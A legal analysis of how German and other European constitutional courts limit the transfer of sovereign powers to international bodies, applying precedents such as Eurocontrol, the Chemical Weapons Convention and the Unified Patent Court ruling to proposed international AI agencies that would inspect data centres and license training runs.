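# European constitutional limits on transferring sovereign powers to international bodies, and what they mean for an international AI agency

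## Constitutional review of treaties and the powers proposed for an AI agency

European constitutions let a state share sovereign powers with international bodies, within limits that constitutional courts determine. Sovereign powers are powers to bind people or firms directly, by ordering, licensing, charging or judging them. Most treaties do not affect these powers, because governments keep their promises to one another through their own laws and officials. A treaty transfers sovereign powers when it lets an outside body's acts take direct effect on the state's territory. The European Union (EU) is the main example. A smaller one is the European Patent Office in Munich, which does not belong to the EU. A patent that it grants for Germany has the effect of a German patent.

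Courts in Germany, Italy, France, Poland and Hungary have set constitutional limits on transferring sovereign powers, mostly in disputes about European integration. These limits now matter for artificial intelligence because researchers have proposed an international agency that would inspect data centres and decide which AI systems a company may train. No constitutional court has ruled on such an agency, so any view of how courts would treat one has to be inferred from cases on other subjects, including patents, rescue funds and central bank bond purchases.

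### From signature to ratification

A treaty normally passes through three stages before it binds a state. First, a minister or envoy signs the agreed text, which commits the state to little more than not undermining the treaty in the meantime. Parliament then votes on it. In Germany, it does this by passing an approval act, a statute that authorises ratification and gives the treaty the force of federal law. Finally, the state ratifies the treaty by formally notifying the other parties that it agrees to be bound.

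Months or years can separate these steps. For example, twenty-nine countries signed the agreement founding the World AI Cooperation Organization, a new body based in Shanghai, on 16 July 2026, according to *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. China became the first country to ratify it more than three months later, when its legislature voted to do so on 6 November, as Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026) reported.

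Constitutional courts review treaties at different stages, some before ratification and some after. If a court finds a conflict with the constitution before ratification, the government can renegotiate the treaty or parliament can amend the constitution. Once a state has ratified, international law does not accept its constitution as an excuse for failing to perform the treaty, except in narrow cases. A state whose court finds a conflict at that stage must therefore breach either the treaty or its constitution until one of them is changed.

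In France, constitutional review comes before ratification. The president, the prime minister, the president of either parliamentary chamber, or sixty members of either chamber can refer a treaty to the Constitutional Council, the French constitutional court. If the Council finds a clause contrary to the constitution, France can ratify the treaty only after amending the constitution. Italy has no comparable procedure. Its Constitutional Court reviews the statute that brought the treaty into Italian law, usually because a judge in an ordinary lawsuit doubts that the statute is constitutional, and this may happen decades after ratification. Poland's Constitutional Tribunal and Hungary's Constitutional Court can conduct a review before or after ratification.

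Germany's Federal Constitutional Court can also intervene both before and after a treaty is ratified. It normally reviews a statute only after the Federal President has signed it and the government has published it, but challengers can contest an act approving a treaty as soon as parliament has finished voting on it. Presidents have tended to wait for the court's decision before signing. In 2012 Joachim Gauck did not sign the legislation on the European Stability Mechanism, the eurozone's rescue fund, until the court had decided whether to block ratification temporarily. After ratification, the court can still carry out two kinds of review. In ultra vires review, it examines whether an international body has exceeded the powers that parliament gave it. In identity review, it examines whether a transfer of powers, or an act based on one, affects the core of the constitution that nobody may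 give away.

A single German voter can trigger constitutional review of a treaty. Article 38(1) of the German constitution guarantees the election of the Bundestag, the federal parliament. The Federal Constitutional Court has derived from the right to vote a right to democratic self-determination, because an election means little if the elected parliament has nothing left to decide. Citizens have used this right to challenge a series of European treaties.

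### The German provisions in outline

Four provisions of the German constitution, the Parliamentary Council's *Basic Law for the Federal Republic of Germany* (1949), provide the framework. Article 59(2) requires a federal statute for any treaty that regulates the Federation's political relations or relates to subjects of federal legislation, whether or not the treaty transfers power.

Article 24(1) reads in full: "The Federation may, by a law, transfer sovereign powers to international organisations." It requires no special majority and lists no permissible purposes, so the court has had to supply most of the limits.

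Under Article 23 of Germany's Basic Law, transferring sovereign powers to the EU requires the consent of the Bundesrat, the chamber made up of members of the state (Länder) governments. If a change to the EU's foundations amends or supplements the Basic Law in substance, it also needs the two-thirds majorities required for a constitutional amendment.

Article 79(3) protects human dignity, democracy, the rule of law and the basic federal structure from constitutional amendment by any majority, and it defines what the court calls Germany's constitutional identity.

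An AI agency outside the EU would ordinarily fall under Article 24(1), with an approval act under Article 59(2), unless its ties to the EU were so close that Article 23 applied instead. Article 79(3) would apply in either case.

### The international AI bodies of late 2026

As of December 2026, no international body outside the EU is known to have the power to inspect an AI company, license its work or order it to stop. The existing ones hold discussions, give advice and coordinate.

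The newest such body is the World AI Cooperation Organization. *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026) lists Russia, Belarus and Serbia as its European founders; Brazil, Cuba, Venezuela, ten African and twelve Asian countries also signed. By November it had 38 founding members and China was still working to get it running, according to *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织* (曹 and 孙, 2026), a report on a Chinese foreign ministry briefing. The organisation plans to provide training, conduct joint research, match countries that need AI technology with those that can supply it, and support the United Nations. *世界人工智能合作组织未来将重点开展三方面工作* (CCTV News, 2026) described it as a platform for exchange that will not place unnecessary constraints on members' AI development. On that description, members transfer no sovereign powers for a court to examine, but a court would look at the decision-making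 rules in the founding agreement rather than at press coverage.

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Camelli and de Mooij, 2026) describes the Dialogue as a two-day annual meeting at which governments, companies and scientists exchange practices and discuss the Panel's reports. The Dialogue does not conduct negotiations or draft binding treaties, and it received no new money from the UN's regular budget.

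The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, has adopted a legally binding treaty on AI, the framework convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It describes the convention as the first such international treaty. The Dutch government's register for the convention shows that the EU ratified it on 15 May 2026, while Canada and Japan, which had signed in February 2025, had not ratified it by June. The convention puts duties on states, which then pass their own laws. Its conference of member states can consult and recommend, but it cannot give instructions to a company.

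The EU's AI Act, a 2024 regulation, places duties directly on companies, and the European Commission can demand documents from providers of general-purpose AI models and fine them. An EU state that joined a global AI agency would therefore be letting foreign officials into a field where it already shares authority with the EU. But it would be giving authority to a body without the EU's elected parliament, court and charter of rights, which have done much to persuade national judges to accept the EU's powers.

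### The powers that researchers have proposed

The most drastic plans come from people who think that advanced AI could kill everyone. Members of the governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research organisation that holds this view, have drafted one such plan. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would halt, possibly for decades, progress towards superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. An Executive Council would govern the agreement. The United States and China would be its first members, and other powerful states might join later. A technical body would coordinate the restrictions and compliance checks. The MIRI team concedes that the political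 will for this does not exist, and offers a staged version that begins with transparency measures.

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has the same aim but would create a more conventional organisation, the International Superintelligence Agency. Each member state would have one vote in its Conference of the Parties, and a Technical Secretariat under a Director-General would do the daily work. A fifteen-member Executive Council would have five seats reserved for the permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten filled by election. France would therefore always have a seat, while Germany, Italy, Poland and Hungary would have to be elected. The council's decisions would bind those four states even when they had no seat and therefore no vote.

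Other authors propose narrower powers. In Völkerrechtsblog's *Should AI Be Organized?* (2026), Jianyun Huang, a legal scholar at Sun Yat-sen University, argues for a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with binding safety standards for high-risk civilian uses, compliance monitoring and dispute settlement. This proposal is separate from the organisation founded at the Shanghai signing eight days before Huang's article was published, which nobody has described as having such powers. Stauffacher's *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks* (2026) would limit binding rules to loss of control over the most advanced systems and their misuse for biological, cyber or military harm. States would cooperate voluntarily on shared testing methods and incident reports, and keep full discretion over everything else. Stauffacher takes the model from banking after 2008, when governments agreed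 common standards for banks whose failure would endanger the whole system and left the rest of banking law national.

The powers in these plans press on the state to very different degrees.

**Gathering information** raises the fewest constitutional problems, at least when a national ministry collects the data and passes them on. In *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari argue that a monitoring network should be the main layer of any AI treaty. It would draw on electricity grid data, semiconductor export records, cloud usage patterns and readings that companies volunteer. A government could supply much of this without any outsider meeting a company. The *Tentative Draft* would go further by requiring a state to report mid-sized training runs before they start, hand over all the training code and give the agency's staff supervised access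 to the data. Training code and data are among an AI company's most valuable secrets.

**Inspecting sites** brings foreign officials onto a state's territory, for which there is plenty of precedent. The International Atomic Energy Agency carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities, and about a hundred international inspectors enforce the Chemical Weapons Convention. Andersson Sundén and colleagues examined 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties from 1959 to 2015. An institution supplied the inspectors 47.4% of the time in treaties with many parties, but 4.9% of the time in two-party treaties, where the states almost always inspected each other. An AI treaty with broad membership would therefore probably need its own inspectorate.

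Scher and colleagues would forbid any cluster of chips more powerful than sixteen of Nvidia's H100 processors outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would cover university laboratories and medium-sized firms as well as the big developers. Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the chips. The plans differ on who decides to send inspectors. In the *Tentative Draft*, a majority of the Executive Council must approve a challenge inspection, which is a visit on suspicion of a breach. Andersson Sundén and colleagues would let unusual computing activity trigger one automatically, because experience in arms control shows that governments are reluctant to accuse a state with a powerful patron. That is sensible, but it removes the vote of a political body, and a constitutional court would probably want to know who is accountable for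 the decision instead.

Setting binding thresholds is a form of lawmaking. The thresholds in these plans apply to training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model.

| Plan | Rule | Who can move the line |
|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | Ban above 10^24 operations; approval and monitoring from 10^22 to 10^24 | Open to change after the agreement takes effect, under the Executive Council's overall control |
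| *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* | Ban above 10^24, or above 10^23 for further training of an existing model; advance reporting from 10^22 to 10^24 | The Director-General alone for thirty days in urgent cases, then the Executive Council |
| Stauffacher | Binding duties from a line between 10^26 and 10^27, combined with demonstrated capability | Periodic review by the UN's Scientific Panel |

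The MIRI ban would have covered models that were already public when the team wrote, including DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that the team puts at about 4 × 10^24 operations, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, at about 5 × 10^24. The last column matters more for constitutional law than these numbers, because no fixed threshold will serve for long. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^26 operations today would take fewer than 4 × 10^24 in three years. Drafters therefore have good technical reasons to let someone lower the threshold quickly, but a parliament that approved one threshold may then find its citizens subject to another. The *Tentative Draft* goes furthest, since it would let an official change the rule overnight. If the Executive Council then failed to reach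 consensus within 24 hours, a simple majority of the members voting could keep the change in force. Huang's plan moves more slowly, through a framework convention to which states add protocols as they agree. If each protocol needed its own ratification, the German parliament would vote on every extension.

**Licensing training runs** involves decisions about individual companies rather than general rules. Both MIRI's agreement and the *Tentative Draft* would require international approval for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations. The *Tentative Draft* gives the agency thirty days to object and treats silence as consent, but lets the agency extend the period without limit. The state can appeal against excessive delay to the head of the agency or its Executive Council, but not to a court. The company that wants to train the model has no remedy of its own in this procedure.

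**Ordering a shutdown** strains constitutional limits the most, since it stops lawful work already under way. Under the *Tentative Draft*, the agency could pause a training run, or a whole class of runs, if monitoring revealed worrying capabilities. The pause would last until the agency judged it safe to continue. To stop a dangerous project, MIRI's agreement relies on pressure against states, first through diplomacy, then sanctions, then other means of disrupting the project.

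A weakness of this ranking is that it assumes the agency deals with companies directly. Under the ban in the *Tentative Draft*, each state promises to prohibit large training runs within its jurisdiction, so a company would be subject only to its own country's law. The draft does not specify whether a pause order goes to the government or to the developer. A drastic order addressed to a government may raise fewer problems under Article 24(1) than a routine licence addressed to a firm, because only the licence clearly takes direct effect within the state's territory.

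Stauffacher argues that agreeing to avoid outcomes that would ruin every country does not meaningfully constrain any country's development, and so does not threaten sovereignty. That argument may be persuasive in diplomacy, but it is unlikely to settle the matter for a constitutional court. The German cases depend largely on who takes the decision and whether voters can hold them to account, and a good purpose does not resolve those questions. The narrow scope of Stauffacher's plan would probably help it more before Germany's Federal Constitutional Court than this argument would.

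### The example agency

None of these plans is a finished treaty, and they differ too much to test together, so this section applies the law to a hypothetical agency. It is a treaty body outside the EU, and no government has proposed it in this form. Companies declare large training runs to the agency, which inspects data centres and licenses every run above 10^26 computing operations. Its council of member states can change that threshold by a two-thirds vote. The members fund the agency through assessed contributions, which are fixed shares of a common budget.

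The threshold is at the lower end of Stauffacher's range and a hundred times the level at which MIRI's agreement would impose a ban. The United States used the same figure in a 2023 executive order on AI, since rescinded. The agency is therefore moderate by the standards of the literature. It permits large training runs under conditions instead of banning them, and it has no separate power to shut down a run it has licensed.

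The agency would still have powers that no international AI body outside the EU has today. A developer in Munich entitled to operate under German law could not begin a large training run without a decision taken abroad. If Germany voted against a lower threshold and lost, the new rule would still apply to German companies. If the treaty instead had a German authority issue the licence on the agency's advice, the developer would deal only with its own state, and whether Germany had transferred any sovereign power would be debatable.

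## Deciding whether a treaty transfers sovereign powers

Anyone who drafts the German approval act for an AI treaty must first decide whether the treaty transfers sovereign powers. The act can rest on Article 59(2) alone unless the treaty does so, in which case the act must also satisfy Article 24(1).

Parliament passes a statute in either case, but the choice of article still matters. Under Article 59(2), the government can conclude many lesser agreements without parliament, and parliament can let the government adopt technical amendments by ordinance (rules that ministers make under a statute). Under Article 24(1), parliament itself must consent to every transfer, and the Federal Constitutional Court checks that the transfer leaves the constitution's basic structure intact.

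### Eurocontrol's bills

The court worked out most of this law in *Eurocontrol I*, a decision of 23 June 1981 about air traffic charges. Six western European states had founded Eurocontrol in 1960 to run air traffic control jointly above 7,500 metres. A commission of government representatives set its policy, and an agency did the operational work. The founding convention, which the Bundestag approved by statute in 1962, allowed Eurocontrol to set and collect charges from airlines for using the upper airspace.

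Below 7,500 metres, each state kept control of its own traffic. Most flights pass through both upper and lower airspace, so in 1970 the member states agreed to issue a single bill for each flight. Germany made two agreements, one with the other states and one with Eurocontrol, that let Eurocontrol collect the charges for lower German airspace too. Eurocontrol deducted its costs and paid the rest to the states. The Bundestag never passed an act approving either agreement. The transport minister put them into effect by an ordinance of October 1971, relying on a clause that parliament had added to the Air Traffic Act the year before.

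Two air tourism companies objected to the charges. The German administrative courts held that only Belgian courts could hear the dispute, and the companies complained to the Federal Constitutional Court that the Basic Law entitled them to a German judge. The court rejected the complaint because it found that Belgian courts protected the companies adequately. It first had to decide whose power Eurocontrol was exercising.

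The court explained that when Germany transfers sovereign powers, it gives up its exclusive claim to govern on its territory and allows law from another source to apply there directly. Eurocontrol's charges met that description because they were binding and exclusive, and because Eurocontrol set the rates and payment terms unilaterally.

Eurocontrol could not enforce its own bills. Its dealings with airlines took a private-law form, and it had to go to a commercial court in Brussels to get its money. The judges held that this form was irrelevant. Under the agreement with Germany, Eurocontrol collected the lower-airspace charges on the German government's behalf, but the judges treated the task as Eurocontrol's own because it set the charge in each case and regulated the procedure. Under the ruling, an organisation can hold sovereign power even if it cannot enforce its own decisions and does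 not keep the money it collects.

### Why parliament must consent by statute

Article 24(1) allows transfers only "by a law", and the court interpreted those words strictly. German constitutional law distinguishes acting by a law from acting on the basis of a law. A minister therefore cannot consent to a transfer by ordinance, even if a statute authorises the ordinance. Article 24(1) also has no exception for minor transfers, unlike Article 59(2), which has one for lesser agreements.

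The court was strict mainly because a transfer changes how the constitution distributes powers, which amounts in substance to a constitutional amendment, and because it can expose people in Germany to the decisions of a body that German legislators do not control.

On that reasoning, the 1971 ordinance looked unlawful, but the court upheld the arrangement based on what parliament had already approved. International organisations develop over time, and the judges did not want to require a new statute for every step. If the founding treaty sets out a future step specifically enough, the original approval act covers it. The act does not cover essential changes to the integration programme, which is the set of tasks and powers that parliament approved. For lesser additions, the court considered a separate statute less necessary the more technical the new power was and the more it merely helped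 the organisation do its existing work.

Billing for the lower airspace easily met this test. Eurocontrol already billed for the upper airspace, the convention mentioned that a state might entrust lower airspace to it, and a single bill was practical. The court regarded the new power as a narrow technical addition. It left open whether handing over control of lower-airspace traffic would have needed a new statute.

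The court's second ground was that parliament had consented by statute. When parliament amended the Air Traffic Act in 1970, it had the two agreements in mind and expressly allowed Eurocontrol to collect the charges. The ordinance only made Eurocontrol's rules applicable in Germany. Because the court had this second ground, it is hard to know how far the exception for technical additions reaches on its own. A cautious government would not rely on the exception without some sign that parliament had foreseen the new power.

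Torsten Stein, who introduced the decision for a journal of international law, suspected that the judges had meant it to have consequences well beyond the case. Stein (1982), in *Der Beschluß des Bundesverfassungsgerichts vom 23. Juni 1981 zu Fragen des Rechtsschutzes*, also reported that the member states had by then signed a protocol returning air traffic control to national authorities. Eurocontrol would keep collecting charges, the power that the companies had challenged.

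### Missiles and the wider notion of transfer

Eurocontrol billed companies, so the case did not test whether a transfer can occur when an organisation deals only with the state. That issue arose when the federal government allowed the United States to station Pershing-2 and cruise missiles in Germany. The Greens in the Bundestag argued that the government needed an act of parliament to do so. The court rejected their application on 18 December 1984 by seven votes to one, with Judge Mahrenholz dissenting (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, 2024).

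The *Headnotes to the Judgment of the Second Senate of 18 December 1984* (1984), the official summary of the court's holdings, state that a transfer can exist even if the organisation has no power to take measures with direct legal consequences for individuals. The court therefore did not accept the narrow view that Germany had transferred nothing because the missile base involved no orders to German citizens. A transfer also does not have to be irrevocable. But Article 24(1) did not stop Germany from providing territory for allied forces in a defensive alliance, or from accepting the alliance's decision-making structures for the use of those forces.

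The Greens could not rely on the importance of the decision either. The court held that Articles 59(2) and 24(1) are exhaustive on the matters they cover, so a decision's significance for the country gives the Bundestag no further right to legislate. The same would presumably apply to AI, so anyone who wants a parliamentary vote on an AI agreement would have to show that it falls under one of the two articles, however high the stakes.

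It is uncertain how much of the wider notion survives. In July 1994 the court ruled on German participation in military operations in the Adriatic, over Bosnia and in Somalia. Nolte's *Bundeswehreinsätze in kollektiven Sicherheitssystemen* (1994) describes the judgment as a move away from the missile decision's approach to transfer. The court relied instead on Article 24(2), which allows Germany to join a system of mutual collective security and accept limitations on its sovereign powers when it does so. According to the headnotes reprinted in Blätter, a German political monthly, parliament's consent to joining such a system also covers German soldiers serving under its military command, provided that the founding treaty already lays the basis for this. The judges described the result as a limitation of sovereign powers.

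The court confirmed in later headnotes, *Leitsätze zum Urteil des Zweiten Senats vom 22. November 2001* (2001), that joining a collective security system still requires an approval act. Once Germany is a member, the system can develop without new consent from the Bundestag as long as the treaty isn't amended, but the government must stay within what the approval act authorised. This rule gives governments a lot of freedom, and supporters of an AI treaty might be tempted to rely on it.

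They would have an argument because, as Nolte explained, the court did not require a collective security system to include the potential adversary. Rules for keeping the peace and an organisation to support them were enough. A treaty between military powers to prevent a catastrophe from AI might fit that description, especially if it provided for joint action against a state that broke the rules. The example agency fits it poorly, because its daily work is to decide what civilian companies may do. Even alliances qualify only if they are strictly committed to keeping the peace, and a German court would probably be reluctant to treat a licensing office as a collective security system. The drafters should therefore plan for Article 24(1).

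### Chemical weapons inspectors in German plants

A treaty can intrude heavily on private business without, in the German government's view, transferring any sovereign power. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 bans chemical weapons and allows inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague into ordinary chemical plants. Germany is among the most frequently inspected states because of its large chemical industry, as the government noted in the *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Ausführungsgesetzes zum Chemiewaffenübereinkommen sowie außenwirtschaftlicher Vorschriften* (Deutscher Bundestag, 2023), a bill to update the German rules.

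The government originally put two bills to parliament in April 1994. The first, the *Gesetz zum Chemiewaffenübereinkommen* (Deutscher Bundestag, 1994), approved the Convention. It rested on Article 59(2) alone, because the Convention regulates Germany's political relations and concerns matters of federal legislation. The government added that approval did not directly affect anyone outside the state. The bill also let ministers put administrative and technical changes to the Convention's annexes into force by ordinance.

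The second bill, the *Ausführungsgesetz zum Chemiewaffenübereinkommen* (Deutscher Bundestag, 1994), set out companies' duties. In the bill's explanatory notes, the government stated that the Convention transferred no sovereign rights to the inspection team. The team can enter business premises, question staff and read records, but cannot order a company to do anything. The leader of a German escort group turns the team's requests into orders. The company can challenge those orders under German law, but this does not delay the inspection.

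Parliament revised these rules in the *Gesetz zur Änderung des Ausführungsgesetzes zum Chemiewaffenübereinkommen sowie außenwirtschaftlicher Vorschriften* (Bundesgesetzblatt, 2024). The changes took effect in early March 2024, according to the German foreign ministry's *Strengthening the Chemical Weapons Convention by updating Germany's legislation* (2024). The main roles are now as follows.

| | Routine inspection | Challenge inspection, after an allegation that the state has breached the Convention |
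|---|---|---|
| Who must tolerate it | Owners and operators of sites with facilities that need a licence or must report under the chemical weapons rules | Owners of land or premises of any kind |
| Who supplies the escort | The Federal Office for Economic Affairs and Export Control | The same office at mainly civilian sites; the armed forces' verification centre at mainly military ones |
| Who gives orders | The escort leader | The escort leader |
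| Who can authorise a search | The act gives inspectors no search power | A German regional court, or the escort leader if delay would be dangerous |

Inspections may take place only in the presence of the escort group, whose members must protect the company's legitimate interests, including its confidential data, and make sure that the inspectors keep to the rules. A company that does not want to open part of its site can show by other means that nothing forbidden happens there, but under the 2023 bill it must grant access if the escort leader finds this explanation insufficient.

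Only German authorities can use compulsion. They can impose fines of up to €20,000 for most breaches of these duties, and they can carry out a search only if facts suggest that it will produce evidence of a violation. The bill also made Germany liable for harm that inspectors cause in their work, as if they were its own officials. The same liability applies if OPCW staff leak confidential information that the organisation received through a German declaration. A company in Germany whose secrets were leaked could therefore sue the German state, which would be able to pay damages.

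The Convention also leaves room for national constitutions. Paragraph 41 of Part X of its Verification Annex requires a state facing a challenge inspection to allow the greatest degree of access, taking into account any constitutional obligations on property rights or searches and seizures. The state may not use this clause to conceal a violation, and if it gives less than full access, it must make every reasonable effort to clear up the suspicion in another way. A German judge can therefore refuse a search without automatically putting Germany in breach of the treaty.

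The claim that inspectors hold no sovereign rights comes from a government defending its own bill. No known judgment confirms it, and there is no clear sign that scholars agree on it. A critic could point out that the escort leader often has little to decide. German law defines the company's duty by the inspection mandate, which the OPCW writes, and Germany breaks the treaty if it refuses to enforce a proper mandate. Under the wider 1984 notion of a transfer, this arrangement might count as one even though every order to the company comes from Germany.

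The government still seems to have the better argument. In the Eurocontrol case, the foreign body itself determined what each airline owed. A chemical company instead deals with German officials who decide on access, and sometimes with a German judge who can refuse the search, and neither needs the OPCW's approval.

### The example agency's powers

Under these precedents, the power to collect declarations seems the easiest to keep outside Article 24(1). Chemical companies report to a German office, and the German authorities pass the data on to The Hague. AI developers could report their training runs in the same way. The example agency receives declarations directly from companies, but this probably makes little difference as long as a German statute creates the duty to report and German officials enforce it. But if the agency could decide for itself what a developer had to disclose, it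 would be imposing obligations on private parties, much as Eurocontrol did with its charges.

Escorted inspections could follow the chemical weapons model, with German officials giving the orders and a German court authorising any search. But much of the evidence in a data centre is in logs and software, which an inspector might examine remotely, without an escort. The chemical weapons act is a partial precedent because it lets inspectors operate permanent monitoring instruments in plants that need a licence. A drafter could provide for similar equipment in data centres, as long as German law required the company to accept it and German officials could have it removed.

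Germany would almost certainly be transferring sovereign power if the agency's inspectors could enter without an escort and the company had to obey them. Leaving enforcement to the German police would not change this, because Eurocontrol's charges were an exercise of sovereign power even though it had to go to court to collect them. A visit that the company could refuse without penalty would not transfer sovereign power, because it would rest on consent. Unescorted inspections would also raise a constitutional problem in France, where the Constitutional Council has objected to foreign investigators acting alone.

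The licence is the clearest case of a transfer. Only the agency could grant one, and its decision would be binding, exclusive and unilateral, like Eurocontrol's charges, but would restrict a developer far more than a charge does. Having a German office issue the licence would not avoid a transfer if the office had to follow the agency's decision. A court would probably ask who really decided, as it did when Eurocontrol collected charges on Germany's behalf. If the German office could reject the agency's advice, the power would stay in Germany.

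The example agency's licensing power alone brings it under Article 24(1), however the drafters arrange the inspections. The approval act would also have to cover any later expansion of the agency's powers. A fee for processing applications might count as a technical addition if the treaty had mentioned it. A power to shut down training runs that the agency had already licensed would be a new kind of power, so the Bundestag would have to pass another statute before Germany could accept it.

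## Getting the right majority in the German parliament

A German approval act can be void even if every member who votes supports it. This happened to the act approving the Unified Patent Court, a common court for patent disputes in most EU states. The Bundestag passed it unanimously but with few members present, and the act needed the votes of two-thirds of all members. Germany needed more than four years to put a valid act in place.

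The case matters for other treaties because Articles 23 and 24 of the Basic Law require different majorities. It is not always obvious which article applies, and a voter can take the government to court for choosing the wrong one.

### A unanimous vote that fell short

Germany signed the Agreement on a Unified Patent Court on 19 February 2013. The agreement gives the court exclusive jurisdiction over many kinds of disputes about European patents, and every participating state must enforce the court's decisions. The agreement could not take effect until Germany had ratified it.

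The Bundestag approved the agreement on 10 March 2017, with about 35 of its more than 600 members present. Nobody asked for a quorum check, and the president of the Bundestag did not announce a special majority, according to the Federal Constitutional Court's press release on its later decision, *Act of Approval to the Agreement on a Unified Patent Court* (2020). Thin attendance is common for uncontroversial bills and would not have invalidated an ordinary statute. The Bundesrat also approved the act unanimously, researchers at the Bundestag noted.

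Ingve Stjerna, a patent lawyer in Düsseldorf, lodged a constitutional complaint at the end of that month. The court asked the Federal President not to sign and publish the act. It listed the complaint among its major cases for 2018 and 2019 but did not decide it in either year, according to *BVerfG cases intended to be decided in 2020* (2020), a note by the law firm Bristows. On 13 February 2020 the court declared the act void by five votes to three.

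### How the court arrived at two thirds

The patent court is not an EU institution, since it rests on a separate treaty between states. The Federal Constitutional Court applied Article 23(1) anyway. In its view, the article covers any treaty that supplements the EU's integration programme or is otherwise closely tied to it, and the judges found several such ties:

- The EU's own treaties already contain a procedure, in Article 262 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, for giving the EU's Court of Justice jurisdiction over these disputes. It requires unanimity, which governments never reached, and the patent agreement took its place.
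- Much of the new court's work would concern rights that EU regulations create, and it had to apply EU law.
- The European Commission and the European Parliament had pushed for the agreement.
- Only EU member states could join.

Article 23(1) requires a two-thirds majority only for changes to the EU's foundations, and comparable rules, that alter the Basic Law in substance. Close ties to the EU do not by themselves trigger this requirement. The court considered the patent agreement comparable to an EU treaty amendment because it took the place of Article 262, which itself requires each member state's approval.

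The agreement also changed the Basic Law in substance, without altering its text. Article 92 gives judicial power to the Federal Constitutional Court, the other federal courts and the courts of the Länder. Giving part of that power to an outside court changes this allocation, and German courts can then no longer protect fundamental rights in the disputes that court takes over. The Federal Constitutional Court held that this is true of any transfer that displaces German courts, whatever the design of the new court.

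The approval act therefore needed the majorities that Article 79(2) requires for a constitutional amendment, which are two thirds of the Bundestag's members and two thirds of the Bundesrat's votes.

### The numbers

The Bundestag had 709 members when it voted on the agreement again in November 2020, so a two-thirds majority required 473 votes, the figure that Taylor Wessing's *Second life of the UPC* (2020) also gives. An electoral reform has since reduced the Bundestag to 630 seats, so two thirds is now 420. The court upheld the reduction in 2024, as the Library of Congress' *Germany* (2024) reported. The Bundesrat has 69 votes, so two thirds is 46.

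| Route | Bundestag (630 members) | Bundesrat (69 votes) |
|---|---|---|
| Article 24(1) | Majority of votes cast | Can object, but the Bundestag can override it, unless another provision requires its consent |
| Article 23(1), ordinary transfer | Majority of votes cast | 35 |
| Article 23(1), change to the Basic Law in substance | 420 | 46 |

Because the rule counts all members, staying away or abstaining has the same effect as voting no. In March 2021 the Bundestag approved a new system for financing the EU by 478 votes to 95. The Bundestag's *Endgültiges Ergebnis der Namentlichen Abstimmung Nr. 1* (2021) also records 72 abstentions and 63 members who did not vote. Under the two-thirds rule, that result would have cleared the threshold by only five votes. In the Bundesrat, each Land must cast its votes as a block, and coalition governments whose parties disagree usually abstain.

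The government would find it hard to get 420 votes for a disputed treaty today. The governing Christian Democrats and Social Democrats won 328 seats in the February 2025 election, which leaves them 92 short. The Greens won 85, so even with all of their votes the government would need some from the Left or the far-right Alternative for Germany.

### The objection of the three dissenting judges

Justices König, Langenfeld and Maidowski mainly argued that a voter should not be able to bring this complaint. In their view, the right to democratic self-determination protects voters only against losing what even a constitutional amendment cannot remove, and a missing majority is a defect of form. They did not think the Bundestag had been bypassed, because it had itself tried to give a permissible transfer of powers a democratic basis.

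The dissenters also predicted that if any voter can challenge the majority by which a law passed, the government and parliament will seek two thirds whenever Article 23(1) might apply, to be safe. Two thirds would then become the rule in practice, including for international bodies with close ties to the EU. They complained that this extends the requirement into an area that Article 24(1) used to cover, where an ordinary federal statute is enough. They thought parliament must also be able to decide such questions by narrow majorities.

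The majority answered that powers, once transferred, are usually "lost", because the German parliament cannot easily take them back on its own. If the transfer was invalid, everything the new body later does lacks democratic legitimation. Voters can therefore insist that parliament transfer powers only in the way the Basic Law provides. The court called this a review of the formal lawfulness of a transfer, a kind of review it had not recognised before.

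Fickentscher (2020), in *Requirements for the delegation of sovereign rights to the European Union*, agreed with the majority of the judges, partly because so few members of parliament could not represent the will of the citizens. But that argument would also count against many valid statutes that the Bundestag passes with few members present. Fickentscher's stronger argument is that the court checks statutes restricting other fundamental rights for errors of form, so it would be odd to exempt those restricting the right to vote. EAPIL's *The European Patent Court*, a commentary published by an association of private international lawyers, doubted that the act changed the constitution and called it peculiar that one person could trigger a review over a formal error.

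The dissenters were probably right about the incentive, since a government that can get a two-thirds majority has little reason to risk a lawsuit by seeking less. But when a government cannot get two thirds, a minority of 211 members can defeat a treaty that may have needed only a simple majority.

### The second attempt

On the day the court published its decision, Wolters Kluwer's *Federal Constitutional Court voids the German UPCA Ratification Law* (2020) called a repeat vote "extremely unlikely" because Britain was leaving the project and the agreement would need amending. Six months later, the government resubmitted the same text to parliament. Its bill, published by the Bundestag as *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zu dem Übereinkommen vom 19. Februar 2013* (2020), argued that Britain's departure did not prevent the agreement from taking effect and accepted that a two-thirds majority was necessary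 in both chambers. The bill's opening words now stated that parliament had complied with Article 79(2).

On 26 November 2020 the Bundestag passed it by 570 votes to 72 with three abstentions, 97 votes more than needed, according to the final count in the Bundestag's minutes. The Bundesrat approved it unanimously on 18 December (Klos 2020, *German parliament clears way for the UPC*). Germany thus fixed the defect without changing the treaty, whereas Hungary's Constitutional Court had held in 2018 that Hungary could not ratify the same agreement under its existing constitution.

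Stjerna filed a new complaint, and another citizen filed one together with a software company and an association. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Order of 23 June 2021* (2021) explains that they could file as soon as both chambers had voted, because a judgment after ratification might come too late.

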